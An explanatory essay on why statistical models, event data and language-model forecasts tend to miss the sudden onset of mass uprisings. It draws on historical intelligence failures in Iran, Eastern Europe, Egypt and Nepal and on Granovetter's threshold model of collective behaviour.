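# Why predictive models miss sudden political mobilization

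## What it means to forecast an uprising

Forecasting an uprising means estimating the chance that large numbers of people will take to the streets against their government. Political scientists use statistical models and, more recently, software that scans the news and AI systems. Governments and aid organisations are interested in the results because an uprising can end a long-established regime within weeks. Many of the models rank countries by risk fairly well, but mass uprisings have repeatedly caught forecasters unprepared, most notably in the Arab world in 2011.

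The 2024 uprising in Bangladesh is a good example of sudden political mobilization. Siddiqui and Roy (2025) recount in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* that students in Dhaka began protesting in early July against a quota system that left only 44% of government jobs open to competition on merit. Students had protested against the quotas before, and at first the clashes stayed small. On 14 July Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina called the protesters children of war-crimes collaborators. Two days later police shot six protesters dead, and a video of one of the killings spread online. Lawyers, garment workers and rickshaw pullers joined the students, and on 5 August Hasina resigned and fled the country after fifteen years in power.

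Sudden mobilization is a rise from little visible protest to mass protest within days or weeks. Its onset is the start of a new uprising, not the continuation or growth of one already under way.

Much protest follows a schedule or a regular pattern. In Argentina, pensioners march on Congress every Wednesday (Ortiz, Burke and Berrada, *2026, the Year of Protests*, 2026), and May Day marches have a fixed date. A calendar is enough to forecast these. Other protests recur with some regularity but no fixed date. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a study of roadblocks in Bolivia, describes systems that fit the regular part of such a series with ordinary statistics and use text-processing software only for the remainder. Success in forecasting recurring protests is little evidence that a model can forecast the onset of an uprising.

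Civil wars and coups also differ from uprisings. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program sets the usual threshold for an armed conflict at 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, in fighting that involves a government. A coup is an attempt by the military or other insiders to remove a ruler. In the kind of uprising discussed here, most participants are unarmed civilians, though there may be plenty of violence around them.

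The data that researchers use do not always match these distinctions. *When the Levee Breaks* (Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari 2022) takes its cases from a catalogue of campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week and aimed at fundamental political change. The campaigns did not have to begin suddenly. The catalogue lists Spain as having an unarmed campaign in every year from 2010 to 2013, because ETA's Basque separatist campaign had by then turned from mostly violent to mostly nonviolent. That campaign was not a sudden mobilization, but a model that fails to forecast it still gets a lower score.

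### Where, when and how large

A government that asks for a forecast may want to know which countries are at risk, when an uprising will start, or how large it will grow. A model can be good at predicting one of these and useless for predicting another.

Models have been most successful at predicting where instability will occur. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues studied political instability worldwide from 1955 to 2003 and built a simple model that distinguished unstable countries from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. However, their model predicted the onset of civil wars and reversals of democracy. Mass protest has proved harder to predict. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Only a Moment in Time?* that researchers know of few robust advance predictors of it. Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) tested four families of explanation on the uprisings of 2011 and 2012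 in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, with mixed results.

The timing of an uprising is harder still to forecast. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari separate structural risk factors, such as poverty, which change slowly, from political precipitants, such as a run of labour protests, which raise the risk over months. They separate both from triggers, the particular incidents that set off an uprising. Risk factors are easy to observe and precipitants are becoming easier, but triggers are so specific to their setting that nobody can record them consistently across countries. Those listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker*, a catalogue of significant antigovernment protests since 2017, include a one-year ban on TikTok and a plan for a luxury island resort in Albania, and a rise of more than thirty percent in the price of diesel in Angola. Governments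 often make decisions like these, and most don't lead to an uprising.

A model can also appear to predict timing well by forecasting that current conditions will continue. Including last year's conflict as an input raises scores sharply, but Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari warn that models that get their predictive power from such inputs often predict onsets poorly.

*Size Matters* (Biggs 2018) found that most demonstrations, strikes and riots are small, and that a few large ones account for the majority of all protesters. Predicting the number of protests therefore doesn't predict how many people will take part. The longer version of *Size Matters* (Biggs 2015) criticizes event counts for treating a gathering of ten the same as one of a million.

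The Bangladeshi case shows how different forecasting an uprising's growth can be from forecasting its onset. Siddiqui and Roy trained a model to forecast the next day's protest activity. On data not used to build it, the model explained about 65% of the variance, a strong result for such a short and chaotic uprising. But it was trained on earlier days of the same uprising, and its most important predictor was recent force against protesters. On 30 June, there was no uprising to supply that data. The model also predicted a count of events, which captures only part of an uprising's growth.

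### Four kinds of forecasting tool

Structural models forecast from features of a country that change slowly, such as regime type or infant mortality, and usually look a year or more ahead. Event-data systems use dated records of protests, clashes and arrests, which people or software extract from news reports. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) uses two of the main sources, ACLED and GDELT. ACLED draws on news, charities and government reports, while GDELT indexes articles from thousands of outlets.

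Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. A user can ask one how likely an uprising is and get an answer in words or as a probability. In an agent-based simulation, the researcher writes rules for many simulated individuals, lets them react to each other, and watches whether protest spreads.

### Scoring a forecast

The data in the table below are invented. On 1 January a forecaster gives each of eight quiet countries a probability that an uprising will begin there during the year. The third column shows the same forecasts divided by ten, for use later.

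| Country | Forecast | Forecast divided by ten | Did an uprising begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6% | Yes |
| B | 50% | 5% | No |
| C | 30% | 3% | No |
| D | 20% | 2% | Yes |
| E | 10% | 1% | No |
| F | 10% | 1% | No |
| G | 10% | 1% | No |
| H | 10% | 1% | No |

The base rate is the share of possible cases in which the event occurs, here two in eight, or 25%. Real base rates are much lower. In Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's data for 1995 to 2013, 6% of country-years (one country observed for one year) contain an unarmed campaign and 15.4% an armed one. Onsets must be rarer than that, since a campaign that lasts four years counts four times. Lead time is the interval between a forecast and the event. If the uprising in A starts on 1 March, the lead time is two months, even though the forecast named no month.

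If the forecaster raises an alarm wherever the probability is at least 50%, A and B get alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that prove right, is then one in two. Recall, the share of events that an alarm preceded, is also one in two, because D came without warning. Lowering the threshold to 20% catches D as well, which raises recall to 100%, while precision stays at 50% because C is a false alarm. If the forecaster raises an alarm everywhere, recall stays at 100% but precision falls to the base rate. Nemkova tested that strategy on monthly escalations of armed conflict in seven countries that the English-language press largely ignores. Always answering yes gave a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.252.

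AUC, short for "area under the curve", can be calculated without choosing an alarm level. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the event above a randomly chosen case without it. The table contains two countries with uprisings and six without, which makes twelve pairs. A ranks above all six quiet countries and D ranks above four, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

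Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's best model for unarmed conflict that didn't use past conflict as an input also had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.98 for armed conflict. An AUC of 0.83 is respectable, but in the table half the uprisings began in a country to which the forecaster had given only a 20% chance of one. A high AUC is easier to get when events are rare, because most of the pairs involve countries that were never in much danger. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari tuned their models on precision and recall for a similar reason. Plain accuracy is a worse measure, since with a base rate of 6% a forecaster who always predicts no uprising is right 94% of the time.

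The Brier score checks the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of cases, pᵢ the forecast probability for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Country A contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and country D contributes 0.64, more than half of the total. The average over all eight is 0.15. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and gave every country 25% would have scored 0.19, so the forecasts in the table do carry some information, if not a great deal.

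### How common protest is, and how often governments fall

On 9 September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment counted more than 107 significant antigovernment protests over the previous twelve months, in more than 57 countries. Thirty-three were still active, and more than 17 of the year's protests had taken place in countries that are not free. By this count, close to three in ten of the world's countries see a significant protest in a year, about five times the rate at which unarmed campaigns appear in the data of Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari. The gap comes largely from definitions. Carnegie counts protests whether or not they seek to change the regime, and its list includes predictable events such as marches for International Women's Day and for the anniversary of a coup.

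Few of these protests bring down a government. *Corruption, Overreach, and Hardship* (Lee and Carothers, 2025) reviews a year in which new demonstrations emerged in more than seventy countries, and names two prime ministers who lost office, in Nepal and Mongolia. Madagascar's president fled in October 2025. Three in seventy is a lower bound, since the paper did not set out to list every fallen government, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

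Larger and more determined movements succeed more often, though less often than they used to. *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (allAfrica, 2026), by the protest and democratisation researchers Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl, summarises the record in autocracies from 1900 to 2019. It defines mass mobilisation as a sustained, organised campaign of more than 1,000 people that aims to change the regime or remove the leader. Before 1980, such campaigns made rulers more likely to fall, but democracy did not systematically follow. From the early 1980s until about 2011, they were strongly associated with both regime change and democratisation. From the Arab Spring to 2019, they were no longer associated with regime collapse.

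That last finding is easy to overstate because it describes an average over a short period. In the underlying study, Dahl and colleagues report that after 2010 the effect of mobilization on the removal of leaders is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also cite a count by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth in which 34% of nonviolent campaigns after 2010 still succeeded, down from over 65% in the 1990s. The study's data end before the uprisings in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar.

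Forecasting an uprising and forecasting the fall of a government are separate tasks. An analyst who had predicted since 2011 that autocrats would stay in power would have a good record without having foreseen any of the protests.

### What a systematic miss would be

Every forecaster makes errors, so a list of unforeseen uprisings does not show that the models are flawed. In the invented table, the forecaster missed the uprising in country D and raised a false alarm over country B, but still got the total right. The eight probabilities add up to 2.0 expected uprisings, and two occurred.

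The column of forecasts divided by ten has the same ranking, so its AUC is still 0.83. But its probabilities add up to 0.2 uprisings where two occurred, and the Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.23. The claim that models systematically miss sudden mobilization means that, where little protest is visible, their forecasts similarly add up to clearly fewer onsets than occur.

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari trained a model on data that ended in 2008 and published its probabilities of unarmed conflict in 2011 for seventeen countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Egypt received 50.7%, Tunisia 0.3% and Bahrain 0.2%. The probabilities add up to about 1.6 expected campaigns, but seven took place. The model still ranked the countries well, with an AUC of roughly 0.85. Because uprisings that year set each other off, the seven campaigns are closer to a single large surprise than to seven independent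 ones.

Forecasts can also be too high. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) compares forecasts of deaths in armed conflict along the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023. A leading early-warning system predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares reached that level. The system had in effect spread the previous year's violence over the neighbouring area. Schincariol developed a competing method, but the explanation is plausible, because a model that relies on recent events will tend to overpredict where there is already trouble and underpredict where there is none.

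Nemkova found both tendencies in language models, again on armed conflict. Llama 3.3 forecast escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least press coverage. GPT-4o forecast none in all 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed the five escalations that occurred. Both models are now well behind the best available, but their results show why a single overall score is not enough. A test has to score quiet places separately and cover many years, including years without a wave of uprisings.

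## Uprisings that surprised forecasters, and warnings that were given

Officials rarely put a probability on an uprising, so their forecasts are hard to score. But their estimates, cables and testimony show some of what analysts told their governments before four well-known surprises: Iran in 1978–79, Eastern Europe in 1989, Tunisia and Egypt in 2010–11, and Nepal in 2025.

People call an uprising a surprise in several situations. Sometimes nobody gave a warning. Sometimes analysts described a risk but didn't say when it would happen. Sometimes a government had a usable warning and did nothing, in which case the forecasters are not to blame.

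### Iran, 1978–79

The Iranian revolution took about a year. Protests spread from January 1978, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi left the country in mid-January 1979, and on 11 February Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who had led the opposition from exile, came to power. For most of that time, American analysts could already see the protests and had to judge whether they would grow large enough to bring down a monarch with oil money and a strong army.

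Until November 1978, most American analysts did not expect the Shah of Iran to fall. *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019), a survey of declassified records, shows that two years before he left, State Department analysts expected "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s". In August 1978 the CIA thought the country was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation, according to Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*. A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah was likely to stay in power for another ten years.

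The agencies were also drafting a joint estimate, *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*, dated 23 August 1978. The CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran* (1984), a later internal review, found no serious speculation in the draft about alternatives to the Shah. The agencies never adopted the draft, and formally dropped it two weeks after the Shah left Iran. On 27 September 1978, the head of the CIA's assessment centre led a briefing for senators, using a talking paper that predicted the Shah "will probably meet the challenge".

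Other officials were gloomier. A House intelligence subcommittee reviewed two daily intelligence digests, and the Center for Israel Education reproduces its notes. Analysts on one digest noted growing restiveness on 14 January 1978, and on 29 January they judged the Shah's Islamic opponents to be stronger than at any time since 1963. By 11 May, analysts on the other saw little room for compromise. In September, however, both teams wrote that the Shah seemed to have recovered his self-confidence.

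That same month, a draft State Department paper found no immediate danger to the Shah but "considerable question" about whether he could survive the next 18 to 24 months. This was close to a proper forecast because it named a period, but the period was much too long. The Shah was gone within four months. The agencies dropped the paper. Byrne recounts that in October Henry Precht, the State Department's Iran specialist, gave British officials a bleak forecast, which both they and his own superiors thought was badly mistaken.

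After the revolution the CIA commissioned a post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), which distinguishes three senses in which intelligence can fail. The analysts had plainly failed to anticipate what happened. They had also missed signs in the summer of 1978 that the Shah was in serious trouble. It was much harder to say whether they had done worse than a policymaker could fairly expect, given the thin information they had. Devlin and Jervis doubted that anyone at the CIA could have grasped the danger much before September.

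CIA analysts were optimistic because they believed that the opposition would split and that the Shah would use force if matters became serious. Devlin and Jervis's most useful finding is that almost nothing short of the revolution itself could have disproved either belief. However long the opposition stayed united and the Shah held back, the opposition could still split later and he could still send in the army. The analysts even took the Shah's restraint as a sign that the unrest wasn't serious, so protest could grow very large without giving them a reason to think again. The two beliefs were also hard to reconcile, because a crackdown would probably have united the opposition. Devlin and Jervis recommended that analysts make sharp, explicit predictions so that they would notice when events began to depart from what they believed. They also found that nobody in the CIA's assessment centre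 had written a paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown.

Policymakers had shown little interest in the question. The assessment centre had only four full-time Iran analysts, according to Lim. Byrne notes that the embassy sent much of its reporting in low-priority formats that senior officials would not normally have seen. "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran," one analyst told the House subcommittee, according to a January 1979 news agency report reprinted in The Mossadegh Project's *Pointing the Finger* (2015). On 11 November 1978, President Jimmy Carter nevertheless complained to senior advisers about the quality of the intelligence. *Policy Perception and Misperception* traces how the press then took up the story of an intelligence failure.

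Accounts differ on when the agencies first considered that the Shah might fall. Devlin and Jervis put it in early November, and the CIA review of 1984 puts it in late November. They may differ because of how the CIA worded its view on 9 November. It wrote that the Shah had substantially reduced the chance of preserving the dynasty with its old powers, which is weaker than saying he might lose the throne. Either date gave a lead time of about two months.

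### Eastern Europe, 1989

In Poland, the communist government reached an agreement with the opposition in April 1989 and held elections in June. The historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote that month that almost no one had imagined the two sides could come together so quickly. In East Germany, protest meetings multiplied from the summer. According to APuZ (2019), a German journal of political education, 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig on 9 October and 500,000 in East Berlin on 4 November, and the Berlin Wall fell five days later. Czechoslovakia's communist government lost power within weeks, and Romania's before the end of the year.

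Kuran (1991) argues in *Now out of Never* that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised everyone involved, including the people who made them, because people habitually hid their opposition. At Kuran's request, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, added a question to a survey of East Germans that ran from 17 February to 15 March 1990, asking whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said that it had taken them completely by surprise.

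The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp reports from other 1990 surveys that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because the protesters were a minority, and presumably a hopeful one. A person could also have had no inkling of a revolution in early 1989 and too much confidence in it by October. Both findings rest on what people remembered in 1990.

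West German polls from the time measured expectations of a different event, reunification. Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* gives the share of West Germans who thought it would happen in the foreseeable future. In 1989, 6% said "absolutely" and 17% "probably", up from 2% and 5% in 1983. Hopes had risen with the reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union, but most people still didn't expect reunification.

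Until the late 1970s, Western specialists usually expected the Soviet system to evolve. Some warned that it was inherently unstable, as the American policy of containment had assumed since the 1940s, but hardly any of them would say when it might break down.

### Tunisia and Egypt, 2010–11

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after a dispute with officials. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled the country four weeks later. Mass protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned after eighteen days.

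There had been several warnings about Egypt. In August 2010 President Barack Obama ordered a secret study of possible unrest in the Middle East. DW's *Advice ignored* (2011), relying on reporting by the *New York Times*, says the study concluded that numerous countries in the region were prone to mass unrest unless they made serious political changes. DW presents this as advice the White House failed to act on. That may be unfair, because the study had still not been formally submitted in late February 2011, and it is unclear how much of it anyone senior had seen before the protests.

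The public warnings were plainer. In June 2010 Michele Dunne and Robert Kagan, who led a group of former officials and Middle East experts, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the administration stood "mute and passive as the predictable train wreck draws nearer". The group also wrote to the secretary of state and met senior diplomats. Dunne later told DW that the administration did not share the group's sense of urgency. She was careful not to claim that she had predicted when the revolution would come.

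Intelligence officials gave differing accounts of their agencies' performance. In February 2011 Stephanie O'Sullivan, a CIA official, told senators that Obama had been briefed late in 2010 on instability in Egypt. But *US Didn't See Egypt (Or Tunisia for That Matter) Coming*, Ditz's article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, reports that the agencies had no information that a revolution on this scale was coming, or what form it might take. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress the same month that the agencies had tracked the unrest well but were "not clairvoyant". In 2012, however, the DIA's deputy director, David Shedd, said analysts had overlooked signs of growing dissatisfaction in the general population. "We missed that," he said. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. intelligence official acknowledges missed Arab Spring signs* (2012) called this a rare public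 acknowledgement.

These officials largely agree on the facts. Shedd, too, said that the agencies had reported popular discontent, though they had missed that it was strong enough to fill Cairo's Tahrir Square. They disagree about whether anyone could have known. Clapper blamed the triggers, which nobody can foresee. Shedd blamed the choice to concentrate American spying on the powerful and neglect the opposition. Devlin and Jervis had made much the same complaint about Iran three decades earlier, so Shedd's explanation seems the better one for why the agencies failed to see how strong the opposition was, though it does less to explain why the protests came in January.

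Warnings about Tunisia, where the wave began, are much harder to find. Ditz writes that the events there caught American officials equally unprepared. Dunne and Kagan's group focused only on Egypt, and Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's statistical model gave Egypt a far higher probability than Tunisia.

### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal's government fell faster than any of these. On 4 September 2025 it banned 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the authorities. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children who showed off their wealth online. According to the timeline in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The 2025 Gen Z Uprising in Nepal*, thousands of people, many in school uniform, had gathered in central Kathmandu by 9 a.m. on 8 September. Demonstrators broke through the first police barricades at 11:38, and the police opened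 fire at 12:37. By evening nineteen protesters were dead. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes. Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned about thirty hours after the first crowd gathered.

Hutaraj Thapa, who then headed Nepal's intelligence agency, says the agency had reported the planned protest in writing. Onlinekhabar's *What went wrong inside Nepal's security apparatus before the Gen Z protests?* (2026) supports that claim with a copy of a report dated 7 September, the day before the shootings. In it, intelligence officers described preparations in Kathmandu and several other cities, a planning meeting of ten to twelve people, and the intended route to the parliament district. They named likely participants and warned that supporters of Kathmandu's mayor, Balendra Shah, might come in large numbers, and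 that there could be provocative or unruly behaviour.

The government therefore had one day's warning, but only of a demonstration, and most of the warning's contents were already public. Thapa concedes that the agency's reports did not thoroughly analyze how much destruction might follow. Officials also expected a modest crowd. Thapa estimated 3,500 to 5,000 people, the Kathmandu police 3,000 to 5,000, and the agency's chief of operations in the valley around 8,000. The police prepared for a largely peaceful event. Much of the second day's violence was a reaction to the killings on the first day, so the agency could not have detected it on 7 September.

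Officials disagree about what they told each other. Oli testified to a commission of inquiry that no security agency had presented concrete information about widespread violence. The army chief, Ashok Raj Sigdel, testified that the intelligence agency and others had told a security committee on 7 September that the protest could become widespread. The commission asked for that committee's decisions but received only attendance records. A district committee that met the same day judged the situation normal. A Home Ministry official told Onlinekhabar that Oli's circle distrusted both Thapa and the agency's reports. Everyone who testified had a reason to blame others, so the report of 7 September is better evidence than any of the testimony. It supports Thapa's claim that the agency reported the protest, but it doesn't show that the agency foresaw the uprising.

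### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once we know how something turned out, that it had been likely all along. Kuran cites two experiments from 1975. In one, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to rate the ending it had heard as the more probable one. In the other, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and after the visits asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, people tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given.

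Kuran (1989) argues that revolutions look inevitable afterwards because they bring hidden conflicts into the open. Hindsight would have led some East Germans to say that they had expected the revolution, so the Allensbach figures probably overstate how many saw it coming. Even so, three-quarters said that they had been completely surprised. Khomeini was also surprised when the Shah fell.

Nepal's Gen Z uprising shows how easily a general diagnosis can be taken for a prediction. In Onlinekhabar's *One year of Nepal's Gen Z uprising* (2026), former prime minister Baburam Bhattarai traces the revolt to the country's economic crisis and adds, "I anticipated this". He had spent years calling for economic transformation, but such a diagnosis applies to almost any year and cannot explain why the government fell when it did. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Understanding the Structural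 Roots of Nepal's Gen Z Movement* puts youth unemployment at 20.8% in 2024, about twice the overall rate, and notes that the ratio has been similar for three decades.

Dated documents protect against false memories, but they can still be read selectively. The House subcommittee already knew how 1978 had ended when it picked the gloomy passages out of the daily digests. Judging whether those passages amounted to a warning would require comparing them with what the same analysts were writing about countries where nothing happened. The Nepali report raises the same problem. Thapa's agency issued daily and weekly reports in a country where demonstrations have been a regular part of politics for more than a decade. If it often warned of unruly behaviour, ministers had little reason to treat 7 September differently.

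### Revolutions that people expected

A list of famous surprises contains only the uprisings that nobody foresaw. It leaves out uprisings that people correctly predicted, which makes forecasters look worse than they are, and predicted uprisings that never happened, which makes them look better. We need the correct predictions to calculate recall, and the false alarms as well to calculate precision.

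False alarms are easy to forget because no event follows them. Byrne writes that after Khomeini took power, American officials tended to believe they could either come to terms with the new regime or wait, because it would soon collapse. It was still in power more than four decades later. Other forecasts are hard to classify. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published a 1969 essay titled *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* He was right to foresee a collapse, but it came seven years after that date.

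The Israeli political scientist Tamir Sheafer and a colleague measured the gap between how much democracy people in 90 countries wanted and how much they had. In their 2008 data, the gap was among the largest in Iran, Thailand, China and Egypt. Sheafer told DW in 2011 that all of these except China had since gone through extreme instability. Three out of four is impressive, but Sheafer announced the result after the events, had no fixed deadline for them, and stressed that the method cannot predict unrest.

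Jack Goldstone, who also led the work on the two-year instability model, made the boldest claim that uprisings can be foreseen in an essay first published in 1993, *Predicting Revolutions: Why We Could (and Should) Have Foreseen the Revolutions of 1989–1991 in the USSR and Eastern Europe*. The essay draws on a theory Goldstone developed from revolutions in Europe and Asia between 1500 and 1850. According to the theory, populations grow, become younger or move to cities while institutions stay much the same. Over decades, this mismatch strains the state's finances, sets elites against each other and makes ordinary people easier to mobilise. Outsiders can observe much of this in advance. Western demographers, for instance, knew by about 1980 that death rates in the Soviet Union were rising.

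The theory's main evidence comes from monarchies and empires that collapsed long before communism existed. This counts in its favour, because it makes 1989 something like an out-of-sample test. The sociologist Randall Collins recalls on History News Network that he used this kind of theory to predict the revolutions of 1989–91. He contrasts the slow breakdown of states, which Goldstone and others study, with "tipping point" revolutions, in which crowds gather until the rulers lose their nerve.

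However, Goldstone applied his theory to 1989 after the fact, when it was easier to see which indicators had mattered. The communist governments of China, Vietnam, Cuba and North Korea survived, so the theory would also have produced several false alarms unless the same indicators, measured in the same way, would have distinguished those countries from the ones whose governments fell, using data from 1988. A forecast that the Soviet bloc was breaking down would not have given anyone reason to expect half a million people in East Berlin on 4 November 1989.

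Kuran, by contrast, predicts that revolutions will "inevitably continue to catch the world by surprise". His position is partly compatible with Goldstone's, because a state can weaken visibly for a decade without anyone knowing the month it will fall. But they disagree about how much the visible weakness reveals. For Goldstone, mortality, public finances and blocked careers show roughly how close a country is to revolution. If Kuran is right, one of two countries with identical figures may be much closer to revolution than the other, depending on what their citizens are keeping to themselves.

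## How small differences between people decide whether protest spreads

Two almost identical populations could behave in opposite ways even if nobody hid what they thought. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this can happen when each person's decision to join depends on how many others have already joined.

### The threshold model

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must have joined a riot, strike or protest before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and Granovetter calls such people instigators. Someone who joins only once half the crowd has joined has a threshold of 50%. Fear of arrest raises a person's threshold and anger lowers it, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons.

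The model runs in rounds. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by round t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% are rioting now, then in the next round everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be rioting, and nobody else will. In general,

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when a round brings in nobody new, which happens when F(r) = r. On a graph with current participation on the horizontal axis and the next round's participation on the vertical axis, F is a rising curve, and a diagonal line marks the points where participation stays the same from one round to the next. While the curve is above the diagonal, each round is larger than the last. Growth ends where the curve first crosses the diagonal from above.

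In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are milling around in a square. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 are rioting. Researchers call this a cascade.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the original riot as the work of a crowd of radicals, and the second event as a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens.

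The effect of a gap depends on where it falls. If the missing threshold were 80 instead of 1, the riot would stop at 80 people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach everyone. At every level of participation L, the number of people with thresholds at or below L must be greater than L.

### A slightly wider spread

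Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds spread around the average. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just beyond that value, it jumped to nearly 100.

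The table below applies his rule to two large populations, both with an average threshold of 25%. The standard deviation is 12 in one and 13 in the other.

| Round | Taking part, standard deviation 12 | Taking part, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 44.9% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 100% |

The wider spread puts slightly more people at the low end, which is just enough to keep the protest growing at around 6% participation, where it is most likely to stall. In the second population, the first four rounds bring in 2.7%, 1.6%, 1.3% and 1.2% of the population, so most observers would think the protest was running out of recruits, but six rounds later nearly half the population is taking part.

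The first population settles at 4%, but it could also settle at close to 100%. The tipping point, the level of participation beyond which growth sustains itself, is just under 9%. If some event brought 10% of this population onto the streets at once, participation would keep growing until almost everybody had joined. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling had drawn attention to such multiple resting points in the 1970s. Granovetter added the question of where a crowd ends up if it starts with nobody taking part, which led to the discovery of the sudden jump.

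Granovetter concedes that the jump has no obvious sociological explanation. It comes from the shape of the curve. In a real crowd, the decisive change might be that a few people went home early, which seems too trivial for anyone to name as the cause of a riot.

### What a survey would miss

A perfect survey of average discontent would give the same result for both populations in the table, so it could not show which was about to have an uprising. A group with higher average discontent can even stay quiet while a less discontented one riots. Macy and Evtushenko imagine a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All its members are eager to act, but none will go first, so they wait indefinitely. All 100 members of Granovetter's original crowd riot, although they are much less willing on average.

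Measuring the spread of thresholds as well would help, up to a point. Suppose a pollster questioned 1,000 randomly chosen people, and all of them knew their own thresholds and reported them truthfully. An estimated standard deviation of 12.2 would still have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.5, which is precise enough to distinguish 12 from 15 but not 12 from 12.4. Under the threshold model, a rough estimate is therefore enough to predict whether an uprising will occur when the spread is far from the critical value. When the spread is close to that value, even this survey would be too imprecise, and no real survey could be this good because people conceal their thresholds or don't know them.

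Chance also affects who turns up. Granovetter supposes that a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and that each crowd is a random sample of 100 people. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0%, so no riot starts. In another 14%, one person has a threshold of 0% but nobody has a threshold of 1%, so only that person riots. Just over half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city's mix of thresholds. Two cities with the same mix of thresholds can therefore have different histories of rioting, and a researcher could not explain the difference from the cities' characteristics.

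A regression, which estimates how outcomes vary with measured characteristics, predicts similar results for two populations that are nearly the same, so it can miss small differences that decide whether protest spreads. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman used regression to look for the characteristics of American cities that explained the racial disorders of 1961 to 1968. He found that only the size of the Black population had much influence, while whether a city was in the South had a weaker effect.

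Granovetter suggests how chance could have produced this result. If each street incident has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a small city with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a larger city with ten has only a 35% chance, even if people in both have the same thresholds. A model can identify the larger city as being at greater risk, but it can't predict which of the ten incidents will grow. If uprisings work similarly, this would help explain why models can rank countries by risk fairly well and still fail to predict when an uprising will start.

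### When randomness makes crowds more predictable

In Granovetter's model, chance affects who is in the crowd, but each person then follows a fixed rule. People join the moment their threshold is met and never before. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this rule in a simulation. They gave each person a probability of taking part,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L the current level of participation, both in percent, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. They also allowed people to drop out again. With m at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, mostly when participation is already close to the threshold. When 1% of the group is active, someone with a threshold of 2% has a 45% chance of taking part. For someone with a threshold of 50%, the chance is about one in 18,000.

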